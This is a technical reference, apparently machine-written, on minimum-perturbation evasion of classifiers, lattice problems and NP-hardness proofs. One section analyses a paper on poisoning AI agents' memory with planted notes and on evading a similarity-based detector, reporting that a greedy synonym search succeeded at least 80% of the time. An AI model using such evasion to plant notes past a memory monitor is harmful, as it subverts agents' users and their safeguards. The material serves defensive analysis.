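# Minimum-perturbation evasion of classifiers and lattice hardness: what NP-hardness results imply for adversarial robustness

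## Minimum perturbations, lattices and NP-hardness

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each input, such as "spam" or "legitimate" to an email. Many trained classifiers change their label when someone alters the input only slightly. In evasion, an attacker alters an input so that a trained classifier gives it the label the attacker wants. The minimum perturbation at an input is the smallest change that flips its label. It is a common measure of robustness because the larger it is, the more an attacker has to alter the input.

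For some classifiers, computing the minimum perturbation can be as hard as finding the point closest to a given target in a regular grid with many dimensions. Such a grid is called a lattice, and finding its closest point is NP-hard, which means that a fast method that worked in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known ones. A reduction published in 2026 linked this lattice problem to evading a text detector. Whether a classifier is safe when the best attack on it is NP-hard to find depends on what exactly the attacker has to compute and on what "hard" means.

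### The minimum perturbation

Write an input as a vector x of n numbers (pixel values, say, or word counts) and a change to it as another vector δ. The minimum perturbation of a classifier f at x is

Δ(x; f) = inf { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) }

where ‖δ‖ is a norm, a measure of the length of δ, and "inf" stands for the greatest lower bound. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, a paper on attacking image classifiers, write a minimum here and call the result the robustness of the classifier at x. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, writes the infimum, which is safer. An input that sits exactly on the boundary between two labels may still carry the old one, while every point just beyond it carries the new one. Then no smallest flipping change exists, only a limit that the attacker can approach as closely as they like.

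Some definitions differ slightly. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a paper on measuring robustness with several attacks at once, requires the altered input to receive a label other than the true one and to remain a valid input (a pixel can't be brighter than white). The minimum perturbation is then zero for an input that the classifier already gets wrong. For inputs classified correctly, the two definitions differ only in the restriction to valid inputs.

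The choice of norm matters more. The ℓ₂ norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. A faint haze over a whole photograph is small in ℓ∞ and large in ℓ₁, whereas one badly altered pixel can be large in ℓ∞ and small in ℓ₁.

For a linear classifier all of this is easy. Such a classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b a constant, and the label depends only on whether the score is positive. The inputs with score zero form a flat boundary, a hyperplane. A change δ moves the score by w·δ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that movement is at most ‖w‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂. To bring the score to zero the attacker therefore needs a change of length at least

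|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

and the change δ = −(w·x + b)w / ‖w‖₂², which heads straight for the boundary, has exactly this length. This is the closed form that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use as the building block of their attack. It ends on the boundary itself, so in their experiments they lengthen the final perturbation by 2% to get across.

The same reasoning works for other norms, with a different norm of w in the denominator. For example, if w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1), the score is 5.

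| Norm of the change | Divide the score by | Minimum perturbation | Change that attains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | the largest absolute weight, 4 | 1.25 | (0, −1.25) |
| ℓ₂ | the length of w, 5 | 1.00 | (−0.60, −0.80) |
| ℓ∞ | the sum of the absolute weights, 7 | 0.71 | (−0.71, −0.71) |

With more than two labels and one linear score per label, the attacker computes the distance to the boundary with each rival label, using one division per rival, and takes the smallest.

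Finding the minimum perturbation is harder for neural networks. A ReLU network alternates linear maps with the "rectified linear unit" max(0, u), which is applied to each number separately and replaces negative values with zero. Two such units can produce the absolute value of u, as max(0, u) + max(0, −u), which has a bend at zero. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is linear throughout a flat-sided region of input space. Finding the nearest point with another label inside one region is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves quickly. But a network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ on–off patterns, or about 10³⁰, and the nearest point with another label could lie in any region.

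There is no general formula for this case, so attackers search. *Adversarial Frontiers* notes that each search returns an upper bound on the true minimum distance. This bound can be loose. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average perturbation of 0.19% of the image's length with their own method and 4.7% with an older one-step method, so the older figure overstated the network's robustness by a factor of about 25. Certification gives a lower bound on the minimum by proving that no perturbation within a given radius changes the label. Zhao stresses that a failed attack, unlike a certificate, may only mean that the search missed something.

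Complexity theory mostly studies yes-or-no questions, so it helps to restate the problem as one. In the decision version, the input is f, x and a radius r, and the question is whether Δ(x; f) ≤ r. This loses little, because anyone who can answer the question for every r can find the minimum by binary search. Twenty answers narrow it to a millionth of a known starting range.

The gap version is less strict. For a fixed factor γ ≥ 1, the minimum perturbation is promised to be either at most r or more than γr, and the task is to decide which. Any answer is acceptable if the promise is false. An algorithm that approximates the minimum perturbation within a factor γ can be used to solve the gap problem by comparing its output with γr. The algorithm always returns a value between the true minimum and γ times the true minimum, so the output is at most γr if the true minimum is at most r, and more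 than γr if the true minimum is more than γr. Therefore, if the gap problem is hard for some γ, so is approximating the minimum perturbation within that factor. Researchers use this to prove that even rough approximations are hard to compute in the worst case.

Most of these ideas predate the current interest in neural networks. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered a spammer who wants to get something close to an ideal message past a filter. They assigned a cost to every possible message and defined the minimal adversarial cost as the lowest cost among messages that the filter lets through. When cost is distance from the ideal message, the minimal adversarial cost is the size of the minimum perturbation. They also defined an approximate version, in which the message that gets through can have up to k times the minimal cost, an approximation factor of k.

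Their main cost function is a weighted ℓ₁ norm, in which each feature has its own cost per unit of change. They observed that the minimum-cost attack on a linear filter with continuous features changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to unit cost. In the example above, if the first feature costs 1 per unit and the second costs 2, the ratios are 3 and 2. The spammer should lower the first feature by 1.67, at a cost of 1.67, and leave the second unchanged, even though the second has the larger weight.

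Lowd and Meek counted queries, because their spammer could not see inside the filter and had to learn about it by sending test messages. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues restate the minimal cost as an infimum and point out that an attacker who already knows the classifier can find a near-optimal instance offline, without queries. That search may still require a great deal of computation. NP-hardness results concern only computation, not the number of queries.

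### Lattices and the closest vector problem

A lattice is the set of all combinations z₁b₁ + … + zₙbₙ of n linearly independent vectors b₁, …, bₙ, where the coefficients z₁, …, zₙ are integers. The vectors are called a basis of the lattice. For example, the corners of the squares on graph paper form a lattice in the plane. Order theory uses the word "lattice" for a different object, a partially ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

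In the closest vector problem (CVP), the input is a basis and a target point t, and the task is to find the lattice point nearest to t. Weisstein, in the encyclopedia entry *Closest Vector Problem*, writes the distance as the minimum of ‖t − Bz‖ over all integer vectors z, where the columns of the matrix B are the basis vectors. Like the minimum perturbation, this is the distance from a given point to a set that has a short description but too many members to list. CVP has decision and gap versions with the same form as those for the minimum perturbation, with the distance to the lattice in place of Δ.

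A lattice has many bases, and some are more useful than others. Take the basis (2, 0), (1, 3) in the plane. Adding twice the first vector to the second gives (5, 3). We can undo that step with whole numbers, so the basis (2, 0), (5, 3) generates the same points. Now suppose the target is (2.4, 1.7). The obvious method is Babai's rounding, which *Learning Grouped Lattice Vector Quantizers for Low-Bit LLM Compression* (2025) describes in three steps: write the target in terms of the basis, round each coefficient to the nearest whole number, and convert back to a point.

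| | Basis (2, 0), (1, 3) | Basis (2, 0), (5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of the target | 0.917 and 0.567 | −0.217 and 0.567 |
| After rounding | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Lattice point returned | (3, 3) | (5, 3) |
| Distance from the target | 1.43 | 2.91 |

The correct answer is (3, 3), and the next closest lattice point is (2, 0), at distance 1.75. With the second basis, the method returns a point about twice as far from the target as (3, 3), although the lattice and the target have not changed.

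Rounding shifts each coefficient by at most one half, but the resulting error in space is that shift multiplied by the basis vector. In the second basis, the vector (5, 3) is long and points closer to the direction of (2, 0), so rounding its coefficient up from 0.567 to 1 moves the answer more than two units to the right, and rounding the other coefficient does not correct this. If (5, 3) is replaced by (101, 3), which generates the same lattice, rounding returns (47, 3), more than 44 units from the target. Trying each coefficient rounded both up and down would not help either, because reaching (3, 3) now takes a first coefficient of −49, while the target's own coefficient is about −27. *Robust Indexing for Challenging Serial X-ray Diffraction Patterns* (2025), which uses lattice methods to interpret crystal images, states that with a sufficiently skewed basis, the error from rounding can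 exceed the true distance by any factor.

In two dimensions, a person can spot a bad basis by drawing it and then fix it by hand. This is not possible in hundreds of dimensions, where finding a basis of short, nearly orthogonal vectors is itself a hard problem. Fast algorithms can improve a basis, the best known being LLL (named after Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász), but they do not generally produce one good enough to make rounding exact. Weisstein credits van Emde Boas with proving in 1981 that exact CVP is NP-hard, and later work has extended the hardness result to approximate answers.

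### P, NP and the direction of a reduction

Complexity theorists judge a problem by how the running time of the best algorithm grows with the length of the input in bits. A decision problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm answers every instance correctly in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of that length. It belongs to NP if every "yes" instance has a short witness that a computer can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed list of 300 names by checking 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300.

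A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short witness. The evasion question, whether a ReLU network's minimum perturbation is at most r, is in NP because a "yes" has a short witness, essentially the perturbation itself or the on–off pattern of the region in which it lies. The certification question, whether the label is constant within radius r, is in coNP because a single counterexample is enough to show that the answer is "no". Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, though no one has proved it.

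Reductions let us compare the difficulty of two problems without knowing how hard either is. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Anyone who can solve B can then solve A by translating it first, so B is at least as hard as A. An NP-hard problem is one to which all problems in NP reduce. The NP-complete problems are the NP-hard ones that are themselves in NP. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce one known NP-hard problem to it.

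Lowd and Meek reduce subset sum, a standard NP-complete problem, to a question about a linear classifier. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether any selection from a given list of whole numbers adds up to a total t. Lowd and Meek build a classifier on yes-or-no features whose weights are the given numbers, add one extra feature with a tiny weight, and label an input positive when its score exceeds t. They then ask whether the extra feature ever affects the label.

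With the numbers 3, 5 and 8, an extra weight of 0.5 and t = 11, the extra feature matters. Switching on the features worth 3 and 8 gives a score of exactly 11, which is not above the threshold, and adding the extra feature raises it to 11.5, which is. With t = 10 the extra feature never matters, because every selection of the other features scores either 8 or less, which an extra 0.5 cannot raise above 10, or 11 or more, which is already above it. Anyone who could always tell whether a feature matters could therefore solve subset sum.

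To show that finding a minimum perturbation is hard, one must start with a hard problem, such as CVP, and turn each of its instances into a classifier and an input. People often get this direction backwards. Some exact solvers write the search for a minimum perturbation as an integer program, and integer programming is NP-hard in general, but this shows only that finding a minimum perturbation is no harder than integer programming. The same search for the linear classifier above can also be written as an integer program, even though it takes only a single division to solve.

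A correct reduction in the correct direction shows that B has hard instances, namely those the translation produces, but not whether such instances arise elsewhere. It also applies only to the exact question in the theorem. For example, Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a feature matters is NP-complete, then give an algorithm that evades the same kind of classifier without answering that question. When every change has the same cost, the algorithm uses polynomially many queries and finds an evasion at no more than twice the minimal cost. They tested it on spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In roughly a sixth to a quarter of the runs, depending on the filter, the search never found a feature to start from. In the others, it came within 17% of the minimal cost more than half the time and never exceeded that cost by more than 50%.

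A published proof can also fail. Li (2026), in *Has MIMO decoding been proved hard from lattice problems?*, re-examined Dean and Goldsmith's claim that an eavesdropper on a certain kind of multi-antenna radio link would have to solve hard lattice problems. Their argument needs to feed a hypothetical decoder random signals of the type it is built for. Li found that the signals they construct generally carry too little noise. One can repair this, but the proof still does not show that the signals follow the required distribution, so it does not establish the claimed hardness. Li adds that this gap in the proof is not an attack on the radio link.

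All NP-hardness results rule out a fast algorithm only if P and NP are different classes, which was still an open question in early December 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on a single day in November that VP ≠ VNP, which theorists had regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The proofs show that computations using only addition and multiplication need more than polynomially many steps for the permanent, a polynomial that looks like the determinant of a matrix without its minus signs. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes the question as the algebraic analogue of P versus NP, but solving it does not settle P versus NP itself.

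Fortnow, writing on 3 December, believes that P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. He also separates the formal question from the practical one, since P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to run, or differ from NP while solvers and neural nets, in his words, "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

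## The 2026 reduction from the closest vector problem to evading a text detector

The 2026 reduction appears in a paper on protecting the memory of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks over many sessions. Such an agent keeps notes and retrieves the few that look most relevant to each new request, so someone who plants a note can influence what the agent does later. The paper proposes a detector that screens each note before the agent saves it. An appendix argues that finding the best way to evade the detector is NP-hard, by reduction from the closest vector problem (CVP). The printed proof has several gaps. Most of them have simple repairs, but the repaired theorem implies less about real detectors than the paper suggests.

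### The detector and the evasion problem

Retrieval and detection both rely on embeddings. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns a piece of text into a vector of a few hundred numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖₂ ‖v‖₂)

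Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The agent retrieves the notes whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the request. The detector compares each new note with recent requests and rejects it if the similarity is unusually high. In the main experiments, the threshold is two standard deviations above the average for harmless notes. The idea is that a harmless note is rarely that close to any request, whereas a planted note must be close to the request it targets.

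The attacker therefore needs a text similar enough to the request for retrieval but not so similar that the detector flags it. The formal problem takes as input an encoder E, the embedding q of one request, a retrieval threshold τ_ret, a detection threshold τ_det, a starting text and a limit r on the number of token edits. A token is a word or part of a word from the encoder's fixed vocabulary. The question is whether some text within r edits of the starting text has a similarity to q between the two thresholds. This is the decision version of the minimum-perturbation problem, with perturbation size measured by the number of edits instead of a norm.

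The paper claims hardness only for this discrete problem. An attacker who could alter the embedding directly would not need to search. Suppose an embedding of length 1 has similarity 0.8 to the request, and the detector rejects anything above 0.6. The angle between the embedding and the request must grow from 36.9° to 53.1°, and the nearest vector at the new angle is sin(16.3°) = 0.28 away. But attackers submit text, and there may be no text with that embedding.

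For continuous changes to the input of a ReLU network, the paper suggests solving the convex problem for each on–off pattern in turn. This isn't fast because there are so many patterns, and the continuous problem is also NP-hard for suitably built networks.

### The published proof

The proof converts a CVP instance with basis vectors b₁, …, bₙ and target t into an evasion problem in five steps.

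1. The vocabulary has n tokens, one for each basis vector.
2. The encoder adds up the basis vectors of the tokens that occur in the text and applies max(0, u) to each coordinate of the sum. Repeating a token changes nothing.
3. If no coordinate of the sum is negative, the embedding is λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, where λᵢ is 1 if token i occurs in the text and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The embedding of the request points in the direction of t.
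5. A text with a high enough similarity to the request therefore gives a lattice point close to t, so anyone who can solve the evasion problem can solve CVP.

The reduction goes in the right direction, since it starts from a known hard problem and builds an encoder from it. But the construction doesn't specify the starting text, the edit budget or the thresholds, and the last step of the proof doesn't follow from the others.

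The condition in step 3 is the easiest to deal with. With a basis vector such as (2, −1), the encoder would output (2, 0), which may not be a lattice point. An encoder with two units per coordinate can preserve negative numbers, because u = max(0, u) − max(0, −u). The reduction can also start from hard instances that contain no negative numbers.

### Zero-one coefficients and subset sum

CVP allows any integer coefficients, but in the evasion problem each coefficient is 1 if the token is in the text and 0 if it isn't. Texts therefore reach only a small part of the lattice, and which part depends on the basis, so the paper's conclusion that the evasion problem subsumes CVP doesn't follow. In the earlier example with the target (2.4, 1.7), the closest lattice point was (3, 3). With the basis (2, 0), (1, 3), this point is the sum of the two basis vectors, so a text with both tokens reaches it.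 With the basis (2, 0), (5, 3), it is the second vector minus the first, and no text reaches it because a token can't have a coefficient of -1. The closest point that a text can reach is then (2, 0), at distance 1.75 instead of 1.43, so even a perfect solver for the evasion problem would give the wrong answer to the CVP question.

Restricting a hard problem can make it easy, so the version with coefficients 0 and 1 needs a hardness proof of its own. The standard proof that CVP is NP-hard happens to supply one. It starts from subset sum, with whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ and a required total s, and uses the basis vectors

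b₁ = (a₁, 2, 0, …, 0), b₂ = (a₂, 0, 2, …, 0), …, bₙ = (aₙ, 0, 0, …, 2)

and the target t = (s, 1, 1, …, 1). The squared distance from t to the lattice point with coefficients x₁, …, xₙ is

(a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ − s)² + (2x₁ − 1)² + … + (2xₙ − 1)²

Each 2xᵢ − 1 is odd, so its square is at least 1 and equals 1 only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. The squared distance is therefore at least n. It equals n only if every coefficient is 0 or 1 and the selected numbers add up to s. So the lattice has a point within √n of the target exactly when the answer to the subset sum question is yes.

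For example, with the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the total 11, selecting 3 and 8 gives the lattice point (11, 2, 0, 2). It differs from the target (11, 1, 1, 1) by (0, 1, −1, 1), so the distance is √3, or about 1.73. If the total is 10, no selection adds up to it. Integer coefficients can still reach 10 by using the 5 twice, but the coefficient 2 adds 9 to the squared distance instead of 1, bringing it to 11. The lattice point closest to the new target (10, 1, 1, 1) is again the one for 3 and 8, at a distance of 2.

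In a "yes" instance, the closest lattice point has coefficients that are all 0 or 1, and in a "no" instance, no integer coefficients give a point within √n of the target. The same reduction therefore shows that CVP is NP-hard both in general and when the coefficients are restricted to 0 and 1.

The reduction can also keep all of CVP by writing the coefficients in binary. For each basis vector b, the vocabulary then has tokens for b, 2b, 4b and so on up to 2ᵏb, instead of a single token. These k + 1 tokens can produce every coefficient from 0 to 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. Adding 2ᵏ times the sum of the basis vectors to the target shifts this range to −2ᵏ through 2ᵏ − 1. For example, with the skewed basis (2, 0), (101, 3), the closest point to (2.4, 1.7) needs the coefficient −49 for the first vector. Seven tokens per vector are enough, because −49 = −64 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1.

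The number of tokens stays manageable because the coefficients of the closest lattice point cannot be too large. The origin is a lattice point at distance ‖t‖ from the target, so the closest lattice point is at most ‖t‖ from the target and has length at most 2‖t‖. Cramer's rule, which solves linear equations using determinants, then limits its coefficients to polynomially many digits.

### Errors in published lattice reductions

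Experts have made similar slips. Kreuzer and Nipkow (2023), in *Verification of NP-hardness Reduction Functions for Exact Lattice Problems*, checked several published reductions with Isabelle, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules. The subset sum proof above, from a textbook by Micciancio and Goldwasser, needed no corrections for the Euclidean norm, but other proofs did.

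The textbook used the same lattice for the ℓ∞ norm, with radius 1. In that norm the distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, so a sum that is off by 1 can still be within the radius. In the earlier example of 3, 5 and 8 with the total 10, selecting 3 and 8 gives a point that differs from the target by (1, 1, −1, 1). This is within the radius, so the reduction gives "yes" when the correct answer is "no". Kreuzer and Nipkow repaired the reduction by entering the sum twice, with the target values s − 1 and s + 1, since only s itself is within 1 of both. When they wrote to Micciancio, he suggested multiplying the first coordinate by a constant such as 2, so that the smallest nonzero error in the sum exceeds the radius.

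The textbook also extended the argument to the shortest vector problem (SVP), which asks for the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice. The proof added the target to the basis and assumed that every shortest vector uses the target with coefficient −1. Kreuzer and Nipkow found a counterexample with the single number 3 and the total 1. No selection gives 1, but the lattice with basis (6, 2), (2, 1) contains 3·(2, 1) − (6, 2) = (0, 1), which has length 1, so the reduction again answers "yes". The coefficient 3 breaks this proof much as coefficients other than 0 and 1 break the evasion proof.

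They also had to correct the reduction to SVP in the ℓ∞ norm in van Emde Boas's 1981 report, though the theorem it was meant to prove still holds. The reduction adds up numbers of both signs where it needs their absolute values, so a quantity that has to be large can shrink to 1 when the numbers cancel. Even with absolute values, that quantity is too small by a further factor.

Machine checking has limits too. Kreuzer and Nipkow used Isabelle to verify that the corrected reductions map "yes" instances to "yes" instances and "no" instances to "no" instances, but they assumed that subset sum is hard and argued only informally that the reductions run in polynomial time. *Finding most likely Delaunay triangulations of imprecise points is NP-hard* (2026) proves its reductions and running times in Lean, a similar system, and warns that a machine-checked proof supports the printed statements only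 as far as the formal statements match them. The published formal proof, Kreuzer (2025), *NP-hardness of CVP and SVP*, has a harmless mismatch. Its abstract covers every p-norm with p ≥ 1 (p = 2 is the Euclidean norm), but the formal statement requires p to be a whole number.

Errors still turn up in new work. Wan (2026) reports that the first version of *Euclidean SVP is deterministically NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor* relied on a published formula that turned out to be false. Wan replaced that part of the proof and dropped the strongest claims.

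### Cosine similarity and distance

CVP minimizes distance, while the evasion problem requires a small angle. These criteria can lead to different points because cosine similarity ignores length. Suppose the target is (3, 4). The point (6, 8) is 5 units away but points in the same direction, so its cosine similarity is 1. The point (4, 4) is only 1 unit away but has a lower cosine similarity. A solver that maximizes similarity would therefore return the more distant point.

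Appending the same large number to the target and to every candidate point fixes this. With 100 as the extra coordinate, the order of the similarities matches the order of the distances:

| Point | Distance from (3, 4) | Cosine | Cosine with 100 appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 5 | 1.000 | 0.99876 |
| (4, 4) | 1 | 0.990 | 0.99995 |

All the extended points lie far from the origin in almost the same direction, so the angle between two of them depends almost entirely on the distance between them. If the extra coordinate is K and the distance is d, the cosine is about 1 − d²/(2K²). For whole-number vectors, two different squared distances differ by at least 1, and a K of a few times the squared length of the longest vector involved is enough to ensure that closer points have a higher cosine. Such a K has only about twice as many digits as that vector's length, so the reduction stays efficient.

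The encoder has to add K once per text. If each token's vector included its own 100, a text with five tokens would have 500 in the last coordinate, and the comparison would fail again. The encoder can add K once by using a bias, a constant that neural network layers commonly add.

### Edits, similarity and detection

The repaired proof links lattice distance to similarity, but the evasion problem measures the size of a change by the number of edits, which the proof does not use. Starting from an empty text, n edits are enough to produce any selection of the n tokens. With that budget, the hard part is deciding whether a suitable text exists, and the minimum perturbation, counted in edits, is not the distance to the lattice.

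The detector has no role in the proof either. The closest lattice point corresponds to the text most similar to the request, which is the kind of text the detector rejects. The reduction works as intended only if the detection threshold is so high that the detector rejects nothing. In the resulting instances, any text gets past the detector, and the difficulty is in getting a text retrieved.

A more direct construction avoids both the lattice and this problem. Give each token one of the numbers in a subset sum instance, all of them positive. Let S be the sum of the numbers whose tokens occur in the text, and let the encoder output the two-coordinate vector (S, s), where s is the required total. If the request's embedding is (1, 0), the similarity is

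S / √(S² + s²)

This grows with S and equals 1/√2, or about 0.707, when S = s. Now put the retrieval threshold just below 0.707 and the detection threshold just above it, close enough to exclude the sums s − 1 and s + 1. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the total 11, thresholds of 0.69 and 0.72 will do:

| Numbers in the text | S | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 0.59 | too low for retrieval |
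| 3 and 8 | 11 | 0.71 | passes both thresholds |
| 5 and 8 | 13 | 0.76 | rejected by the detector |

The starting text is empty and the budget is n edits. Since no number is negative, applying max(0, u) changes nothing, and a text passes exactly when its numbers add up to the total. A fast method for the evasion problem would therefore solve subset sum. This proves the paper's intended result, that the discrete evasion problem is NP-hard for piecewise-linear encoders.

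The lattice version still has an advantage over subset sum, which is hard only when the numbers are long. If they are small, a computer can keep a table of all the sums it can reach, which takes about n times s steps. An encoder that stores numbers in 32 bits could not represent the hard instances exactly. CVP can be hard even when every entry of the basis and the target is 0 or 1, provided there are enough dimensions. Part of Wan's proof builds such instances from the problem of choosing sets from a list so that together they contain every item exactly once. The solutions have coefficients 0 and 1, so the repaired lattice reduction applies to these instances directly. It shows that retrieval can be hard even with short numbers, although the reduction still does not involve the detector.

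### Randomised reductions and the choice of encoder

The paper states its result as NP-hardness "under randomized reductions". A randomised reduction makes random choices and may translate some instances wrongly with limited probability. It supports a weaker conclusion, because it rules out a fast algorithm only if NP also differs from RP, a class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve. The qualification is unnecessary here because neither the reduction from subset sum to CVP nor the repairs use randomness.

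Ajtai proved in 1998 that the shortest vector problem (SVP) in the Euclidean norm is NP-hard under randomised reductions. When Kreuzer and Nipkow wrote in 2023, nobody had found a deterministic reduction. Wan (2026) gave one in *NP-hardness of SVP in Euclidean Space*, using results from algebraic geometry.

The choice of encoder is a more serious limitation, and no repair of this kind removes it. In the reduction, the encoder's table of token vectors is the lattice basis, so every CVP instance produces a different encoder. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm solves the evasion problem for all of these encoders. A detector in use has a single encoder, whose table was learned from text, and the theorem leaves open whether the evasion problem is hard for that encoder.

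The theorem covers only piecewise-linear encoders, which excludes all six encoders in the paper's experiments. They are transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and their attention layers multiply and normalise numbers in ways that are not piecewise linear. The paper lists this restriction among its limitations, but still treats the hardness result as ruling out attacks that choose tokens freely, and presents synonym replacement as the remaining gap. But the attacker only has to find one text in the band for the encoder in use, and in the paper's tests a simple greedy search over synonyms succeeded at least 80% of the time.

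## A neural classifier whose minimum perturbation is the distance to a lattice

The attacker on the text detector had to choose whole tokens. An attacker on an image classifier can change each number in the input by any amount, but the minimum perturbation can be just as hard to find. The construction below, which is this reference's own but uses standard parts, turns every CVP instance into a ReLU network and an input. The network only has to check whether its input is very close to a lattice point, which is easy, while the attacker has to find the lattice point nearest to the original input.

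### Accepting only points close to the lattice

Let B be a square matrix whose columns b₁, …, bₙ are a basis of the lattice L. An input x has coordinates u = B⁻¹x in this basis, and x is a lattice point exactly when all of them are whole numbers. Write d(u) for the distance from a number u to the nearest whole number, and let

S(x) = d(u₁) + … + d(uₙ)

The classifier answers 1 if S(x) is at most a small positive tolerance η, and 0 otherwise.

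Suppose the classifier accepts x, and let z be the vector u with each coordinate rounded to the nearest whole number. Then x differs from the lattice point Bz by (u₁ − z₁)b₁ + … + (uₙ − zₙ)bₙ. By the triangle inequality, this difference has length at most ηβ, where β is the length of the longest basis vector. So every accepted point lies within ηβ of the lattice.

Now take a target t with label 0. Moving t to the nearest lattice point flips the label, so the minimum perturbation is at most dist(t, L), the distance from t to the lattice. Conversely, if a change δ flips the label, then t + δ lies within ηβ of some lattice point, so dist(t, L) ≤ ‖δ‖ + ηβ. Together these give

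dist(t, L) − ηβ ≤ Δ(t; f) ≤ dist(t, L)

The argument works in any norm, provided that β is measured in the same one.

### The tent map

The only part that is difficult for a ReLU network to compute is d(u), which has a bend at every integer and half-integer. A finite network has finitely many bends, so it can compute d only on a bounded range. *On the CVP for the root lattices via folding* (Corlay, Boutros and colleagues, 2019) notes the same obstacle for the modulo operation. But the range can be very wide, because the number of bends can double with each layer.

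The tent map T(v) = 2·min(v, 1 − v) rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second. Two ReLU units compute it there, as 2·max(0, v) − 4·max(0, v − ½). Applying T is like folding a strip of paper in half and stretching it back to its old length. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, works out what repeated folding produces. In the present notation, k + 1 applications give

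Tᵏ⁺¹(u/2ᵏ) = 2d(u) for u between 0 and 2ᵏ

For k = 0, the formula is the definition of T. For larger k, the first fold turns u/2ᵏ into u/2ᵏ⁻¹ if u is in the left half of the range, and into (2ᵏ − u)/2ᵏ⁻¹ if it is in the right half. If the formula holds for k − 1, the remaining k folds return 2d(u) or 2d(2ᵏ − u), which are equal because 2ᵏ is a whole number.

A network with one hidden layer would need 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 units to produce this wave, because each unit adds at most one bend along a line. The folded version needs two units in each of k + 1 layers. Telgarsky used such waves to prove that some deep networks can't be approximated by much shallower ones unless the shallower ones are exponentially large.

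Two adjustments remain. The coefficients of a lattice point can be negative, so the network first computes w = u + 2ᵏ⁻¹, which moves the range −2ᵏ⁻¹ to 2ᵏ⁻¹ to 0 to 2ᵏ. And if w falls outside that range, two or more folds return 0, so the classifier would accept everything far from the origin. A penalty prevents this. The network replaces d(u) with

D(u) = ½Tᵏ⁺¹(w/2ᵏ) + max(0, −w) + max(0, w − 2ᵏ)

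This is exactly the distance from u to the nearest whole number in the permitted range. It is never smaller than d(u), so accepted points still lie within ηβ of the lattice. The upper bound on the minimum perturbation also holds if the coefficients of the lattice point closest to t are in that range.

### Layers, bits and the gap

If the basis vectors have integer entries, the earlier argument from Cramer's rule shows that each coefficient is at most 2‖t‖βⁿ⁻¹, so k only needs to be slightly above log₂‖t‖ + (n − 1)log₂β. In 100 dimensions, with a target and basis vectors of length at most 1,000, k = 999 is enough.

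The network then has 1,000 hidden layers, one per fold. (*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), which uses the same waves to approximate x², counts layers the same way.) The first layer has 4n units, two for the fold and two for the penalty in each coordinate. Each later layer has 2n + 1 units, where the extra unit carries the summed penalty forward. The network in the example has about 201,000 units in total. The number of units grows polynomially with the length of the CVP instance, as a reduction requires.

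The weights of the folding layers are simple constants, but the first layer contains the entries of B⁻¹ divided by 2ᵏ. In the example these are fractions with up to about 2,000 bits in the denominator. Their size is still polynomial, but ordinary hardware would not evaluate the network correctly. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, and each fold uses up one. After about 25 folds, a value that started near the middle of the range is exactly 0, so a network with 1,000 layers would accept inputs far from the lattice.

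It remains to choose η. If the basis and the target consist of whole numbers, all squared distances between them are whole numbers too. The CVP question is then whether the squared distance is at most some whole number R or at least R + 1. The corresponding distances, √R and √(R + 1), differ by more than 1/(2√(R + 1)). With

η ≤ 1/(4β√(R + 1))

the error ηβ is less than half of this gap, so we can choose a radius r between √R and √(R + 1) − ηβ. The minimum perturbation is at most r if the answer to the CVP question is "yes" and more than r if it is "no". Writing down η takes only about as many digits as β and R do.

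If t is itself a lattice point, the classifier already accepts it, so the reduction checks for this case directly and answers "yes". Any other integer target is at least 1 away from the lattice and gets label 0.

This completes the proof that computing minimum perturbations of ReLU networks is NP-hard for continuous inputs. Because η can be made even smaller, the minimum perturbation is also hard to approximate, to within almost the same factor as the distance to a lattice.

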